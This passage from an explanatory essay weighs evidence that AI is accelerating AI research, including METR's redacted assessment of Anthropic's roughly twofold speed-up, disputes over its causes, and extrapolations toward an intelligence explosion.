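By this calculation, the loop would have to be a little less than twice as strong. A shortfall of five to ten times, as in Naam's estimate, would mean those 16 points had raised research productivity only 1.3- to 1.6-fold. This is possible, since writing code faster doesn't speed up the experiments that test it.

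However, such numbers come from a period when people still did much of the research. A tool that saves time on a few tasks has a limited effect, and each further improvement may help more as fewer tasks are left for people. Cunningham and colleagues believe the last link is already getting stronger. An estimate from 2026 is therefore good evidence that no explosion is under way yet, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation. Naam accepts that he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

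### What each kind of history would imply

If hardware had produced most past progress, we should expect AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips to find it harder to speed up progress. They would have to make up for the missing hardware gains as well as accelerate the smaller gains from algorithms. This would favour Hanson's view that hardware determines the pace of progress. It would also favour a takeoff over years, because chips need factories and electricity.

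If algorithms had produced most of AI's progress, researchers could keep improving them on the chips they already had. That would make a sudden lead in software and a takeoff within months more plausible. This is closer to Yudkowsky's view, although steady progress in algorithms would not by itself support the idea that a single discovery could change everything.

These are reasonable first guesses, but the split and r measure different things. The split compares algorithms with hardware, while r compares algorithms with the research that produced them. Two invented fields show how far apart the answers can be:

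| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in compute | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 1.3-fold | 10-fold |
| Yearly growth in research input | 1.1-fold | 20-fold |
| Algorithms' log-share of progress | 10% | 68% |
| r | 2.8 | 0.77 |

In field A, hardware produced nearly all the progress because few people were working on algorithms. Those people got a great deal out of each increase in effort, so automated research would accelerate. In field B, algorithms produced most of the progress, but only because research input grew enormously, so automated research would slow down if the chips stayed fixed.

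A history dominated by hardware also leaves open an intelligence explosion driven by hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips or builds more chips. Davidson has estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, although both figures may be too high. Both are higher than most estimates for software. The hardware loops would start more slowly, since each round requires physical production, but they could continue after software reached its limit.

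An algorithm-led history, for its part, may have depended on a supply of research compute that would stop growing if hardware were fixed.

Tadepalli's simulations suggest that knowing the split would barely help predict whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli estimated that software accounted for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon, with a range from 31% to 71%. Learning the exact share would remove only about 1% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, because capability usually improves fast enough whatever the share is. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

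## Is AI already speeding up its own algorithmic progress?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase came from AI. If so, the feedback loop has started, but this doesn't show that r is above 1 or that progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

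### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and forecasts for a future model. METR received no payment other than free use of Anthropic's models for the work. It did not test the unreleased models itself.

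Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. It removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders can examine the benchmark calculation but must take much of the rest on trust.

There is some reason to want more than the company's own summaries. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2" in its public August risk report, but called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found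 it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Two years of progress in one

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Rate since October 2025, relative to earlier |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
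| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the wider range, 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, and that most of the alternative distributions fit the data about equally well. So the wider range is the better guide to what we can conclude from the benchmarks alone.

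METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Epoch AI assumes, doubling the index's slope squares the yearly growth factor of effective compute. For example, tenfold growth a year would become hundredfold growth.

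The shape of the curve is also open to dispute. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and found that this jump and a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data well. METR had argued against a jump alone, and the newest unreleased models support that argument because they continue the steeper trend. But a jump combined with a smaller acceleration would give a lower forecast for next year than a straight doubling.

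### Why METR gave AI most of the credit

METR had Anthropic's records of training compute and was confident that faster growth in it had not caused the acceleration. The change would have been hard to miss. Suppose training compute had been growing fourfold a year and had supplied half the earlier progress. To double total progress by itself, it would have had to grow three times as fast on a logarithmic scale:

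4³ = 64-fold a year

Kaplan's later statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is consistent with METR's conclusion. However, dprkay points out that ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't necessarily rule out a single large step, such as the move to Mythos.

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration has less public evidence behind it. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believed that causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and most of METR's reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

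The figure also does not mean that AI was doing the research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

### Who gets credit for the extra experiments?

Better models come from progress in both algorithms and hardware, and better algorithms come from both research labour and research compute. METR's statement is about training compute and doesn't cover how much more compute Anthropic gave its researchers for experiments.

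Tadepalli's case that it would have given them more rests on the formula labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45 for software progress, in which the benefit of one more unit of compute is proportional to

(labour / research compute)^0.55

If AI triples the effective amount of labour, that benefit rises 1.83-fold. At a constant price, it then pays to add compute until the ratio is back where it started, which means tripling research compute as well:

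| | Labour | Research compute | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI assistance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With AI assistance only | 3 | 1 | 1.83 |
| With AI assistance and matching compute | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Splitting METR's 80% in the ratio of the exponents attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

The price of compute may not be constant, though. A company has to buy extra chips for experiments or take them from training runs and paying customers. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a language model's summary of Tadepalli's post, AI would be credited with 80% of the joint gain only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, or if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds such slow adjustment hard to believe of a company that constantly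 argues over how to allocate its chips.

The exponents are uncertain too. Tadepalli took them from a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. If companies spend on each input according to what it contributes, labour's exponent should be below 0.55, because Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute. That would cut AI's share further.

The argument lacks a measurement of Anthropic's research compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that total includes training and serving customers. Research compute would also explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than its old trend. Tadepalli has shown what a sensible company would probably have done, which is a good reason to doubt the 80% but weak evidence for exactly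 44%.

The division matters for policy because a cap on research compute would have held the threefold speed-up in the example above to 1.83-fold. It also matters for the debate about whether compute limits an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. If research compute did grow faster at Anthropic, the doubling is much weaker evidence against that view.

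### The gain OpenAI had in 2024

A different explanation does not require AI to be speeding up research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist responded to the METR report by comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's records on the ordinary Epoch index. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed about constant. Anthropic's slope did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025, and the sparse data suggest it has also been about constant since.

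So each company sped up once. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration should have a different cause, when it could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

This is a strong objection to treating the doubled slope alone as evidence of AI assistance. It fits METR's belief that other causes mattered in late 2025. Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning could also speed up progress, even if total compute grew no faster.

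But reinforcement learning probably can't account for everything in 2026. Anthropic's pretraining loss fell that year, and better pretraining methods or a larger model would explain that more easily than reinforcement learning would. METR also had internal data on reinforcement learning when it made its estimate, although readers can't see how it used that data.

### If the acceleration compounds

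Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's result nearly at face value and works out what it implies about researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Better algorithms supply only part of progress. If they used to supply half and training compute stays on its old path, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
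2. Labour is only one input to better algorithms. If labour and research compute matter equally and only labour speeds up, its increase must be the square of the result, or four- to ninefold.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's estimate for the present is therefore about tenfold, as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside.

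In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them 12 times as fast. Cotra notes the agreement, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence. Anthropic's contributors were also reportedly merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also of METR, drew the more modest conclusion that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good as before. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, had thought even a fourfold increase in productivity very unlikely.

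Tadepalli's argument affects step 2. If research compute rises along with labour, step 2 doesn't need the squaring, and AI making researchers only two to three times as productive is enough to explain the same doubling. That is easier to reconcile with Kwa's figure, and it would mean Cotra's tenfold estimate is much too high.

Cotra expects better models to speed up researchers further, so that they produce the next models sooner. In the past year, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at its old pace. If its speed doubled each time it made that much progress, the next such gain would take six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks. The intervals would keep halving and add up to one year, at which point the extrapolation gives infinite progress. Cotra similarly writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence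 within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the pace instead stayed at double the old one, that year would bring only another two years' worth of progress.

One doubling can't show which of these curves Anthropic is on. The compounding curve also assumes that research speeds up faster than ideas get harder to find.

### What to look for next

dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the index should keep rising at about that rate while AI takes over more of the research, or slow down once training has little room left to shift towards reinforcement learning. If Cotra is right, the index should keep accelerating while training compute stays on its previous trend. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was nearer 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and only recently reached 2-fold, which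 would favour Cotra, but the error bars are too wide to tell the two patterns apart.

OpenAI's models provide another test. They have already had their gain from reasoning, so a second lasting rise in their rate of improvement would be hard to attribute to reasoning and would point to AI assistance. The evidence so far is mixed, since improvement in their ability scores sped up less in 2026 than improvement in their pretraining loss.

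Neither curve shows how much of the progress came from AI labour and how much from research compute. Separating the two would require records of how much compute Anthropic's researchers used. If their compute use rose above its earlier trend as AI tools spread, Tadepalli's division would look about right. If it stayed on trend while progress doubled, METR's 80% would be easier to defend. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how the company allocates its compute and how much of its research is done by AI.

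Benchmarks may also get worse at showing an acceleration. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. dprkay adds that an index built from benchmarks may be biased towards straight lines, because people write harder tests as models improve. A straight line over the next year would therefore be only weak evidence against compounding, while a clear upward bend would be strong evidence for it.
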